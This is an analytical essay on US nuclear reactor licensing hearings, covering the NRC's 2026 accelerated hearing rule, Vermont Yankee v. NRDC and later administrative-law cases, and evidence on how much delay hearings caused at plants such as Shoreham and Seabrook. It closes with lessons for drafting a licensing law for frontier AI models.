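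The court accepted the agency's description of the test but warned that it could reconsider if boards applied the test more restrictively. It also found the NRC's reasons for the change adequate, because the agency needed only a rational basis for expecting informal hearings to be quicker and still fair, not proof that they were better.

The ruling gives only limited support to informal hearings. The court accepted this particular procedure, which had independent judges and disclosure and still allowed some cross-examination. It did not hold that an agency could replace a reactor hearing with a round of written comments. If an NRC board routinely refused cross-examination, even where a witness's answers were crucial, intervenors would have a good reason to go back to court.

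### The rule of November 2026

The 2004 rule made hearings less formal but did not impose binding time limits. In 2005 the NRC adopted model milestones, a set of target dates. Boards had to start from these dates when setting each schedule and manage the case accordingly (NRC 2005). The agency now concedes that cases sometimes ran well past the target dates.

New deadlines have since made that harder to tolerate. The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 to speed up nuclear licensing, set deadlines for certain combined licence applications that reuse an approved design at or beside an existing reactor site. The NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of formally accepting the application, any hearing within two years, and the final decision within 25 months. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to decide any application to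 build and operate a new reactor within 18 months and any application to keep an existing one running within a year. It also ordered the agency to streamline its hearings.

The milestones alone would have exceeded the order's limits in most contested cases. The NRC therefore wrote a rule with three tracks based on an application's complexity.

| Track | Typical applications | Usual time for deciding the application | Expected time for the hearing |
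|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without a previously approved design; some enrichment and waste facilities | 18 months | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | Licence renewals, most amendments, early site permits, reactors using a certified design | 12 months, or up to 18 where the NRC aims to be quicker | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Certain small increases in power and amendments that follow an approved template | Set by the type of request | Under six months |

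Accounts of the deadlines differ. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the American Nuclear Society's news service, reported that the hearings themselves must finish within 18, 12 and six months. The National Law Review analysis, which cites specific pages of the Federal Register, links the 18 and 12 months to the application review schedule and gives the shorter times for the hearing. The second reading fits better with the NRC's announcement that it would finish most hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months. It also fits the order, since an 18-month hearing would leave no time for anything else.

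The tracks do not cover licence transfers, enforcement cases, appeals by companies whose applications the NRC has denied, or the hearing just before a plant with a combined licence starts up. These follow other schedules. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) separately covers hearings that nobody has requested.

Starting earlier saves the most time. Under the old practice, a board usually waited for the staff to finish their review before it took evidence. It must now begin as soon as practicable after admitting a contention. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that this could be within weeks and that the hearing would end no later than the staff's technical review. In the flood case, the hydrologists would argue over the company's application while the staff were still reviewing it. This works well when the dispute is about something already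 in the application, but less well when the answer depends on information that the staff have asked the company to supply.

Each hearing notice must also state a "Standard Hearing Completion Date". The case can continue after that date, but some hearing schedules speed up, and a contention that raises a new issue must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record. Under that standard, the intervenor must generally show that the issue is significant and that the new evidence would probably have changed the result.

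The March proposal allowed enough time for one hearing on the original contentions and a second on contentions prompted by later information, even if the two did not overlap. The date would normally fall when the board was due to decide the first round. Issues that emerged still later would have to be critical. The NRC also proposed that a late contention should not count as pending until the board had found good cause for it, so that nobody could hold up a licence merely by filing one. It interpreted the order's deadlines as applying to the board's decision, not to appeals.

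The final rule reduces disclosure too. The staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and the other parties may leave out non-public drafts and certain internal communications, as many already did by agreement. In the proposal, the NRC justified lighter discovery by saying that technology had made information easier to get. That is a good argument for documents in the agency's public online library, but a weak one for an early draft in which the company's engineer calculated a higher flood level, because that draft would not be in any public record.

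### What critics objected to

Industry lawyers had long complained about the older procedure. The law firm Orrick called it "formalistic, lengthy and costly" and said parties had sometimes litigated for years over issues with little effect on safety or the environment. The NRC proposed changes to reduce these burdens, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) puts the expected savings at $51.7 million over five years for the agency and participants combined.

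Even so, the industry's lawyers did not support every part of it. In April 2026, Pillsbury, which has represented clients in these cases for decades, endorsed the proposal's aims but warned of "unintended and potentially counterproductive outcomes". Pillsbury (2026) described the separation of rulings on standing and contentions as an attempt to save effort. Applicants also had good reason to dislike the plan for early argument on the merits, which the NRC later dropped. They would have needed to prepare expert evidence against every objection, including those a board would have thrown out for lack of support.

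Intervenors had more to lose from the same plan. They would have had to argue the flood case in detail within weeks, before seeing the company's documents. The ban on non-lawyer representatives, which the NRC also dropped, would have hurt small local groups most, because many cannot afford a lawyer.

The agency kept the early hearings and the completion date, which may be harder on intervenors than anything it gave up. Under the NRC proposal, new and materially different information would be enough to excuse a late contention only until the completion date. After that, a stricter test would apply. If the hearing finishes before the staff do, as Pociask expects, the staff's final safety report may come out after that date. An intervenor who finds a mistake in the report would then face the stricter test, even though nobody could have found the mistake sooner. The D.C. Circuit upheld the contention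 rule in 1990 but left room for a later challenge over almost exactly this problem.

The NRC answered in March that critical issues rarely emerge so late, and that its experience showed the deadlines would give parties and boards reasonable time to raise and resolve disputes, respectively. But that experience comes mostly from hearings that began after the staff had finished. The National Law Review analysis predicts the first cases under the new rule within a few months.

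## Why courts may not add procedures: Vermont Yankee v. NRDC

Intervenors can challenge the NRC's 2026 hearing rule in court, but arguing that longer hearings or fuller disclosure would be fairer will not be enough. Since 1978, federal courts have generally had no power to demand more procedure from an agency than Congress, the Constitution or the agency's own rules require. Vermont Yankee v. NRDC, the decision that established this limit, grew out of a dispute about the waste from a reactor in Vermont.

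### The reactor and the waste rule

In December 1967, the Atomic Energy Commission gave the Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation a permit to build a plant at Vernon, Vermont. When the company applied for an operating licence, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected, and a hearing began in August 1971. NRDC wanted the licensing board to consider the environmental effects of reprocessing the plant's used fuel and disposing of the waste. NRDC relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major action before taking it.

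The board refused, and in June 1972 an appeal board upheld the refusal. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), the appeal board thought it impossible to assess reprocessing plants that nobody had yet identified, and said the issue should be considered when those plants were licensed. The court learned that the reactor would produce about 160 pounds of plutonium waste a year, which would remain dangerous for 250,000 years.

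In November 1972 the Commission took up the issue in a separate rulemaking. It proposed a table of standard figures for the effects of the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mining to waste disposal. Licensing boards would include these figures in each reactor's cost-benefit analysis. The figures came from a staff report, the Environmental Survey, which had found the effects slight.

The Commission held a two-day hearing on the proposal in February 1973, without discovery or cross-examination. It released the survey and its background documents beforehand, accepted written and oral statements, and reserved the right to question the speakers itself. One coalition at the hearing represented 79 groups and individuals, including NRDC. On waste, the Commission relied heavily on Frank Pittman, the head of its own waste division, whom the opponents could not cross-examine. He testified that stored waste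 would release no radioactivity "under normal conditions". In April 1974 the Commission adopted the table, known as Table S-3.

The rule also made further discussion of these effects unnecessary in individual licensing cases. Opponents who had been unable to question Pittman in the rulemaking would therefore have no chance to do so in a reactor hearing, where cross-examination was then normal.

### The appeals court's ruling

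NRDC challenged both the rule and the licence. In July 1976, Chief Judge David Bazelon, writing for the D.C. Circuit, set aside the parts of the rule on reprocessing and waste and sent the licence back to the agency. He accepted that courts should not normally tell an agency which procedure to use, but he thought they should check that outsiders had a real opportunity to participate and that the agency had taken "a good, hard look" at the main questions. He thought Pittman's assurances did not deal properly with the uncertainties and the disagreements among experts. The agency had to air those disagreements, though it could choose from many ways of doing so.

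Judge Edward Tamm agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought the record was too thin to support the rule, but he did not object to the procedure. He thought the agency could fix the problem by explaining and documenting Pittman's conclusions, without another oral hearing.

When the case reached the Supreme Court, the parties disagreed about what Bazelon had decided. NRDC said he had found only that the record was inadequate. Yet it had earlier told the NRC, the Commission's successor, that complying with his ruling would require cross-examination, discovery and the power to summon witnesses. The NRC also thought the ruling criticized both the evidence and the lack of direct confrontation with witnesses. The justices concluded that the appeals court majority had struck down the rule mainly because of the procedures used to make it.

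### The Midland case

The Supreme Court heard the Vermont case together with one about two reactors that Consumers Power wanted to build at Midland, Michigan. A coalition called Saginaw, which included the United Automobile Workers, had intervened against the construction permit. It submitted 119 environmental contentions and later said that 17 of them raised the possibility that saving energy could make the plant unnecessary. But it did not attend the environmental hearings in May and June 1972, and it told the board that it had not "chosen to search the record" for evidence on the disputed points.

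The board granted the permit. In 1973, after the record had closed, federal officials issued guidelines telling agencies to consider energy conservation as an alternative to projects like this one, and the Commission ruled in another case that boards should not automatically exclude evidence about conservation. Saginaw asked the Commission to reopen the Midland case. The Commission refused, saying that intervenors who wanted to raise such a new idea had to state it clearly and offer some support for it.

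The D.C. Circuit reversed the Commission on this too, holding that the environmental statement was defective because it did not examine conservation. It also faulted a safety report by the agency's expert advisory committee for mentioning "other problems" without explaining them. Although nobody had asked the board to send the report back, the court held that the board should have done so to get an explanation that a layman could understand.

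### What the Supreme Court decided

In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot require an agency making a rule to do more than follow the Administrative Procedure Act's basic steps (notice, comments and a brief explanation). The agency must follow these steps but may choose to add others. Justice William Rehnquist wrote the opinion for all seven justices who took part.

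Rehnquist argued that agencies know their industries and so are better placed than judges to design procedures for them. He also worried that if judges could decide afterward that some other procedure would have been better, no agency could know in advance what would satisfy them. Officials would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial for every rule, and informal rulemaking would lose its speed and flexibility.

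Rehnquist also objected to judging an agency's choice of procedure by the record that resulted. The agency had to choose before it knew what the participants would say, and he called the appeals court's approach "Monday morning quarterbacking". He did not accept that more procedure necessarily meant better evidence. An agency making an ordinary rule can use studies and knowledge that never came up at a hearing, so the transcript does not show everything it knew. The Commission had made a similar point in 1974, noting that the advocates of trial-type procedures had never said what they would have proved with them.

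This last argument is weaker than the others. Opponents often want to question a witness to find out what he knows, so they cannot say what they will discover. But predictability is a real concern, and a court has no obvious way to tell an agency beforehand how much dialogue will be enough.

The company had applied for Midland in 1969, and the hearings had taken 14 days. Rehnquist wrote for the Court that undoing all that seven years later because one report referred to problems discussed in other public reports "borders on the Kafkaesque". The Court accepted that the agency had to consider every significant environmental effect. But it said intervenors must make their participation "meaningful" by telling the agency what they were claiming and why it mattered, rather than hinting at problems and later complaining that the agency had ignored them.

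The Commission had required objectors to show only enough to make "reasonable minds" inquire further, and the Court thought this well within its discretion. The 1989 contention rule is more demanding because it requires facts or expert opinion at the outset, but both rules assume that objectors should provide some support for their objections. Saginaw was an easy case for the Court because the group had largely stopped participating. An intervenor who stayed, offered evidence and was rejected on a technicality would have a much stronger complaint.

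### What courts can still enforce

Under Vermont Yankee, courts may still enforce procedures that Congress has required. When the D.C. Circuit struck down the NRC's ban on contesting emergency drills in 1984, it was enforcing the hearing right that Congress had granted in section 189a. Likewise, the FDA cannot eliminate the opportunity for a hearing that section 505 gives a drug company.

The Court noted that constitutional due process may entitle people to procedures beyond those a statute requires when an agency's decision affects a very small number of them, each for individual reasons. This is more likely to help a company that stands to lose a licence it already holds than members of the public who fear a general risk. Rehnquist also left open whether judges could correct a "totally unjustified departure" from long-settled procedures. Under older decisions that Vermont Yankee left in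 place, courts make agencies follow their own binding rules. A court could therefore overturn the decision of an NRC board that ignored the disclosure rules, even though the Commission might lawfully amend those rules for future cases.

Courts also still review an agency's reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court sent the waste rule back to the D.C. Circuit without upholding it, and said the judges were free to agree with Tamm that the evidence did not support the rule.

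By then the NRC had issued an interim version of the table, and it issued a final one in 1979. The final version still assumed that no waste would escape once the government had sealed it in a repository, which became known as the zero-release assumption. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1983), NRDC complained that the figures hid the uncertainties behind this assumption. In 1982 a divided D.C. Circuit held all three versions unlawful. Bazelon, by then a senior judge, wrote the main opinion. He no longer relied on the lack of cross-examination but objected that the NRC had admitted the assumption was uncertain and had still kept that uncertainty from affecting any licensing decision.

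The Supreme Court reversed him again, 8–0. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc.*, Justice O'Connor (1983) said a court should ask whether the NRC had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice, and she found that it had. The agency had discussed how water might enter a repository, such as through a geological fault or human intrusion, and had explained why it thought this unlikely. It also used the assumption only to estimate the environmental impact of a single reactor, not to choose a disposal site. And it had deliberately overestimated other releases by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository closed.

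O'Connor added that judges should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". [sic]

Such deference makes it hard to win by attacking a forecast. The country still has no permanent repository for the used fuel from its power reactors, but a wrong forecast is not unlawful if the agency gave sensible reasons for it at the time. Courts can still overturn an agency's rules, however, so the title of a law review note on the case, *Return to Vermont Yankee And the Foreclosure of Judicial Review*, goes too far. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit threw out a later NRC rule on waste storage because the agency had not considered what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. The NRC held back final decisions on the affected licences until it adopted a replacement in 2014.

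### When a "hearing" has to be a trial

Courts will enforce a statutory right to a hearing, so what Congress meant by "hearing" matters a great deal. Many statutes, like section 189a, use the word without adding "on the record", the phrase that calls for formal procedures.

In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), a dispute over charges for the use of freight cars, the Supreme Court held that a law requiring a "hearing" before a rule was made did not entitle the railways to a trial-type hearing, and that written submissions were enough. The ruling did not settle what "hearing" meant in individual cases, and the appeals courts disagreed. In 1978, in a case about heated water from the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, the First Circuit presumed that when a statute called for a hearing on a particular permit, Congress wanted a formal one. Five years later the Seventh Circuit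 presumed nearly the opposite and let the NRC use written submissions to decide on a change to the licence of a thorium plant in West Chicago.

In 1989 the D.C. Circuit took another approach. It accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's own reading of "public hearing" under a doctrine known as *Chevron*, by which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The First Circuit, which had avoided the question in the Citizens Awareness Network case in 2004, adopted the same approach in 2006.

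The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although the Court said that earlier decisions based on *Chevron* remain precedent. An agency applying a new licensing law therefore could not assume that a court would accept its view that "hearing" meant an exchange of documents, though the court might not require a trial either.

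### Later cases

Vermont Yankee concerned rulemaking, while licensing is adjudication. In 1990, in a case about company pensions, the Supreme Court applied the same principle to individual decisions, holding that judges could not add procedures where no statute requires a formal hearing.

The Supreme Court reaffirmed the principle in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). In 2006 the Department of Labor had said that its regulations did not entitle mortgage-loan officers to overtime pay. In 2010 it reversed that position without first asking for comments. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency explain its regulations without a comment period. But since 1997 the D.C. Circuit had required one when an agency significantly changed a settled interpretation, reasoning that this amounted to changing the regulation itself.

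All nine justices rejected that requirement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that it might or might not be wise policy, but that only Congress or the agencies could impose it. She noted that a court could still find a change of position arbitrary if the agency ignored people who had reasonably relied on the old one. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the decision, also titled *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n*, predicted that challengers would therefore attack the substance of agency decisions more often. It warned that this could tempt judges to impose their own policy preferences or make outdated policies harder to change.

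### Bazelon, Leventhal and the critics

In March 1976, four months before Judge Bazelon's Vermont Yankee opinion, the D.C. Circuit upheld a federal rule reducing lead in petrol. Bazelon and his colleague Harold Leventhal agreed with the result but wrote separately about how judges should handle science. Bazelon thought that judges without technical training could not reliably weigh scientific evidence and would do harm by trying. He wanted them to insist instead on an open procedure, in which experts could expose one another's mistakes and the public could see how the agency had reached its decision. In Vermont Yankee, he repeated that reviewing an agency's procedure would intrude less than second-guessing its technical judgements.

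Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned properly, though he did not want them to choose the right level of lead. He thought review would mean little if they could not follow the argument, and that Congress had given them the job knowing they were not scientists.

Both positions have a weakness. Bazelon's method needs some of the knowledge he thought judges lacked, because a judge who does not understand waste storage will struggle to tell whether cross-examining Pittman would have revealed anything. Leventhal's method depends on judges noticing when they have stopped checking the agency's reasoning and started substituting their own. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled out Bazelon's remedy "in no uncertain terms", as Legal Planet's *(Vermont) Yankee Go Home!* (2010) puts it. That left something like Leventhal's method, which the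 Court then weakened in *Baltimore Gas* for cases involving scientific predictions.

The 1978 decision had critics from the start, and Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) called its likely impact "widely disputed". In the Harvard Law Review that year, Richard Stewart defended the appeals court's attempts to adapt a 1946 statute to complicated modern rules, while Clark Byse defended the Supreme Court's view that this was not the judges' job. *A British View of Vermont Yankee*, which compares American practice with the British inquiry into a nuclear reprocessing plant at Windscale, reports that other critics feared the decision would lead agencies to guess what judges wanted and adopt more formality than they needed.

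The Court had used the same fear to justify its ruling. Neither side was entirely right, because an agency that knows the minimum procedure still does not know how strong a record a court will expect. Bazelon had made a similar point in 1976, observing that whether a court finds the evidence too thin or the procedure inadequate, an official learns that the statutory minimum was not enough.

Some scholars doubt that courts ever fully obeyed Vermont Yankee. *Connecticut Yankee in King Rehnquist's Court* suggests that only "a surface reading" of the decision would imply that it ended judicial innovation. The D.C. Circuit still requires agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule, although the Administrative Procedure Act does not explicitly require this. In 2008 Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued that the requirement was hard to reconcile with Vermont Yankee.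 Participants' access to the studies would be more secure if a statute guaranteed it.

### What this means for drafting a licensing law

Anyone drafting a licensing law for frontier models should assume that courts will generally not add participation rights that the law leaves out. If Congress told an agency to license models after inviting public comment, outsiders could comment, and those entitled to sue could challenge the agency's reasons. But a judge could not let them question the developer's engineers merely because the science was difficult or the stakes were high, which were essentially the arguments that NRDC made about nuclear waste.

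The agency could later take away any such rights it granted itself. The NRC reduced discovery and cross-examination in 2004, and cut disclosure again in 2026, without any change to section 189a. A right that must survive a change of leadership at the agency therefore has to be spelled out in the statute. Congress would need to specify who may become a party, which of the developer's documents they may see, whether they may question witnesses, and whether the hearing must finish before the model's release. If Congress wants a formal hearing, it should use the words "on the record".

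Congress could reasonably leave some procedures to the agency, because nobody has run a licensing hearing for an AI model and a procedure fixed in statute is hard to change if it proves slow or useless. Congress could guarantee a few rights and let the agency add others as it gains experience. But the agency could then choose to add none, and under Vermont Yankee a court generally could not overrule it for that choice alone.

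## How much delay hearings cause

Before Congress guarantees anyone a hearing on a licence, it will want to know how much time the hearing would add. Americans argued about this throughout the 1970s, as the time needed to plan, license and build a reactor grew from six or seven years to ten or eleven. In 1978 the Carter administration sent Congress the Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative*, the bill's main aim was to overhaul the NRC's trial-type proceedings, which critics had long considered prone to delay.

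Supporters of reform gave higher figures. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act (H.R. 11704 -S.2775)* put the total time at twelve to fifteen years and said regulation took up the overwhelming majority of it. It also reported critics' view that intervenors were deliberately dragging cases out, and said Canada could build a more complex reactor in six years. But comparing total times can't show how much of the difference comes from hearings, because companies also have to wait for agency staff, courts, suppliers and lenders.

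### Time on the critical path

A project's "critical path" is the chain of steps that determines the earliest date it can finish. A hearing causes delay only when it is on that path, meaning the agency would have made its final decision sooner without the hearing.

Suppose the NRC's staff need 18 months to review a reactor application, and a licensing board needs nine months to hear a dispute about flooding. If the hearing runs from month 6 to month 15, it doesn't delay the decision, because the staff's review lasts until month 18. If the board waits for the staff to finish, as boards usually did before the 2026 rule, the same hearing delays the decision to month 27. The Vanguard USA reported that Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, said a contested hearing under the new rule "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning it will never be the step that determines how long the whole process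 takes.

Holding a hearing while the staff is still reviewing the application can slow the review, even when the hearing ends first, because the engineers who testify for the staff are often the ones doing the review. That delay would appear in the statistics as staff time.

Some very long hearings have not interrupted a reactor's operation. Entergy applied in 2007 to renew the licences of two reactors at Indian Point, north of New York City, and New York State and environmental groups contested the application until a settlement in early 2017. Both licences passed their expiry dates during the case, but the reactors kept running because federal law keeps an existing licence in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. The parties still spent heavily on lawyers and experts.

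The mandatory hearing on a new reactor used to come at the end of licensing, the worst point in the schedule, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). Even then, the hearing process could delay approval by less time than it took. The Commission held its mandatory hearing on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in September 2011 and approved the licences in February 2012. But it could not have approved them before late December, when it finished a separate rule certifying the revised reactor design. The hearing therefore delayed approval by a few weeks at most, although more than four months passed between the hearing and the decision.

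Lawsuits also need to be treated separately from hearings because they usually start after the agency has decided. The company can keep building unless a court or the agency suspends the licence. If a judge sends a licence back to the agency, the cause may be a flaw in the staff's environmental review that has little to do with the hearing.

### Shoreham and Seabrook

People who blame hearings for the decline of nuclear power often cite Shoreham, on Long Island, and Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire. Seabrook opened years late, Shoreham never entered commercial service, and both cost many times their first estimates.

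| | Shoreham | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| Application to build | 1968 | 1973 |
| Construction permit | April 1973 | July 1976 |
| Plant essentially complete | 1984 | 1986 |
| Low-power licence | July 1985 | May 1989 |
| Full-power licence | April 1989 | March 1990 |
| Early cost estimate | $65–75 million | Under $1 billion for two reactors |
| Final cost | About $5.5 billion | About $6.5 billion for one reactor |

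The costs include interest and are not adjusted for inflation, so high inflation in the 1970s accounts for part of the growth. Shoreham's first estimate was also for a smaller reactor.

The hearing on Shoreham's construction permit opened in September 1970, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued the permit 31 months later. Local opponents contested the case at length, so the hearing probably added time at this stage, but 31 months is an upper limit on the delay it caused. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Commission was not doing the environmental analysis the law required. The Commission had to change its reviews of reactors nationwide, and Shoreham would have had to wait for that work even if no one had contested its permit.

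Construction then took about eleven years, and the licensing board had little to do with how long it took or what it cost. The Long Island Lighting Company, which owned the plant, struggled with design changes and low productivity on the site. In August 1983 the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during a test. New York's utility regulator later found that the company had spent about $1.4 billion imprudently and refused to let it recover that money from customers.

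The last part of the delay is harder to attribute. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC made a full-power licence depend on workable emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a reactor. In February 1983 Suffolk County's legislature decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around Shoreham, and refused to adopt a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, but in 1985 a licensing board found that the company had no legal authority to carry out important parts of the plan.

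In 1987 the NRC changed its rule to assume that state and local officials would do their best to protect people in a real accident, whatever they said beforehand. The following year a board expelled the state and county from the case for disobeying its disclosure orders. The Commission granted Shoreham's full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could close it, and it never operated commercially.

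Seabrook's construction permit took about three years, compared with an average of about two and a half in the late 1970s, so the hearing and everything else unusual about the case added perhaps six months. Work then stopped twice because of a dispute over the plant's cooling-water tunnels to the sea. The Environmental Protection Agency approved the tunnels, withdrew its approval and then restored it, and the NRC halted construction while the approval was unresolved. According to the Cato Institute, this stopped work for more than half a year. Opponents had pressed the issue before both agencies, but work stopped mainly because both had authority over the tunnels.

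The next interruption came in 1984, when the main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, nearly ran out of cash. It suspended construction for several months and gave up work on the second reactor. The first was ready in 1986. That September, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to submit emergency plans for the six towns in his state within ten miles of the plant, so the company again had to write a substitute. It filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, while the reactor stood idle. The licensing board approved the plan for New Hampshire's towns at the end of that year and the one for Massachusetts in November 1989. The plant received its full-power licence in March 1990.

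The two finished plants therefore waited about five years and just under four years for permission to run at full power, mostly because of emergency planning. Whether the hearings caused this delay depends on what would have happened without them. The obstacle came from the NRC's emergency rule and the refusal of the governments responsible for the roads and police to take part in planning. Even without hearings, the NRC's staff would have had to decide under the rule whether a plan could work without those governments. Dropping the rule would have removed the dispute even if the hearings had stayed. The hearings gave the governments a place to defend their position and probably made the wait longer, though nobody can say by how many months.

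The states also had powers outside the licensing hearings. New York controlled the rates that Shoreham's owner could charge and eventually bought the plant. A quicker hearing might have produced a licence in 1986 or 1987, but the state would still have opposed running the reactor.

### What studies of delay found

Two famous cases can't show what usually happened. The best systematic evidence from the period comes from a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan economic analysis. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979) examined 24 projects that had recently received construction permits and 84 reactors at the construction stage.

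Ehrlich defined delay as the difference between a target date and the actual or latest expected date. The NRC set the targets for licensing, and the utilities set their own for loading fuel. He treated a reactor as needing several inputs, including labour, materials, management, finance and government approval. When a project slipped, he looked for the input that was missing at the time. He was in effect looking for the critical path, so a slow hearing would not count as the cause if the company had not yet raised the money to build. He based most of the classification on agency records and checked his judgements by telephoning utilities about a random selection of projects.

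Weak demand for electricity and difficulty raising money caused the longest delays, which together averaged more than a year and came mostly after licensing. Safety and environmental questions that the NRC had to settle during licensing caused the next longest, with a median of about six months and a range from zero to two years. Public participation, including objections settled informally, added about six months on average. Duplication between state and federal reviews, poor construction management and labour disputes together typically added a few months.

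Licensing reform therefore could not have reduced about two-thirds of the delay. The remaining third amounted to 12 to 18 months for each reactor, and most of that had nothing to do with public participation. Ehrlich thought approving standard designs could cut 12 to 18 months from the safety review, but he expected the bill's changes to public participation, which included limits on trial-type hearings and some funding for intervenors, to save no more than a few months. He doubted these changes would speed up licensing at all if opponents challenged them in court.

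The six-month figure could be too low. If the target dates already allowed some time for a hearing, as sensible ones would, Ehrlich counted only the overrun. The figure could also overstate the delay from hearings, because it includes informal interventions that never reached a board. Ehrlich published the study in the month of the Three Mile Island accident, so it doesn't cover the later emergency-planning disputes that held up Shoreham and Seabrook.

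Other evidence from the time also indicates that hearings were a secondary cause of delay. In surveys that the Federal Power Commission began in 1967, utilities blamed late power plants on suppliers 154 times, labour problems 142 times and regulatory problems 51 times. A category that combined legal challenges, weather and other causes came up 34 times. These counts don't measure how many months of delay each problem caused, and the early surveys came before opposition to nuclear power peaked. In a doctoral thesis on the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing, Cohen (1979) examined the claim that public participation caused undue delay. Case studies from the same period traced delays mainly to the regulator's own uncertainty about reactor safety, and found that most attempts by intervenors to hold up a licence failed.

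That finding makes it harder to separate delay caused by hearings from delay caused by staff review. An intervenor might raise a question that the staff had not resolved, and the staff might then spend six months on it, even though the hearing itself took only a few days. Those six months count as delay caused by the intervenor only if the question was trivial, because the staff should have spent the time on a serious question anyway.

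Later research has focused on cost. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus reported in *Energy Policy* in 2016 that the cost of American reactors was rising steeply even among those finished before Three Mile Island. Their figures exclude interest, the main way that delay makes a plant more expensive, so idle time alone could not have caused the rise. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT reported in *Joule* that indirect expenses, such as engineering and site supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. They also found that later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first.

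Changing safety rules made engineers redo their drawings and left workers waiting for instructions. Both would appear as indirect expenses in this research, so regulators may still be partly responsible for them. But most of those rules came from the agency rather than from decisions in contested hearings.

At Vogtle, a more recent project, the construction problems, delays and cost increases all came after the NRC had issued the licences. The owners had the licences by February 2012 and expected to finish the reactors in 2016 and 2017, but the reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. The cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The builders had started with an unfinished design and had trouble with prefabricated parts, and the reactor's supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

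### How long recent hearings have taken

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described hearing delays in strong but general terms when it rewrote its hearing rules in 2026. In *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* (2026), the agency said that past adjudications had gone well beyond the 12 to 18 months in which it must now complete most licensing. The proposal aimed to complete cases in 8 to 14 months. Newsroom America, reporting the final rule, wrote that earlier hearings "often took years".

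The length of a case is a poor measure of the delay it caused. Counting years would include Indian Point, where the reactors ran throughout, and amendments that the staff put into effect while the hearing continued. It would also include time spent waiting for the applicant to revise its plans. NRC officials acknowledged in the proposal that objectors often file new contentions because the applicant has changed the application or new information has appeared.

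The agency's case is much stronger for new reactors, because their permits have to wait for the board's ruling. When the hearing also had to wait for the staff's review, almost all of the hearing time delayed the permit. The NRC could remove most of that delay by holding the hearing earlier, without restricting what objectors may argue or which documents they may see. It chose to add those restrictions as well, but they probably save less time than the earlier hearing does.

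### The projected savings

In its March proposal, the NRC estimated that the new procedures would save $51.7 million from 2026 through 2030. Economists usually value later savings less than immediate ones, so the agency also gave discounted totals of $46.0 million at a 3 percent rate and $39.6 million at 7 percent. It expected the cost of making the change to be minimal.

The estimate covers savings to industry, the government and the public from reducing the burden of contested hearings. Companies would pay for fewer hours from lawyers and expert witnesses, and the NRC's judges and staff would spend less time on each case. The agency recovers most of its budget through fees on licence holders and applicants, so part of the government's savings should also go to industry. Intervenors save if their lawyers have less to do, but the estimate does not include the loss to an opponent who no longer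 gets a useful document or a chance to reply.

The estimate came with the proposal and may not fit the final rule, which left out the plan for early argument on the merits. That plan was meant to speed up decisions but would also have added work for applicants, so dropping it could have raised or lowered the savings.

The total saving the NRC expected is small for this industry. In 1979 Ehrlich estimated for the CBO that each month of licensing delay added $8.9 million to the cost of a large reactor. At that rate, a six-month delay at one reactor would cost $53.4 million, even without adjusting for almost fifty years of inflation. That is slightly more than the NRC expected the rule to save everybody over five years. Economists criticised the CBO's figure for including the general rise in prices during the delay, which a utility could partly offset by investing its money in the meantime.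 Even so, the gap suggests that the NRC was counting mainly litigation costs. If it had expected the rule to bring several large reactors into service months earlier, its estimate of the savings should have been far higher.

### Did hearings make reactors unaffordable?

Ehrlich calculated that an 18-month delay would add about 7 percent to the cost of nuclear electricity. If the effect is proportional, the six months of delay he attributed to public participation added a little over 2 percent, which is too little to explain why reactors came to cost several times their original estimates.

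The timing of the industry's decline also suggests causes other than hearings. Utilities ordered about 30 reactors a year between 1972 and 1974, but in 1975 and 1976 they cancelled more orders than they placed. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and they were having trouble raising capital, while the hearing process had not suddenly become harsher.

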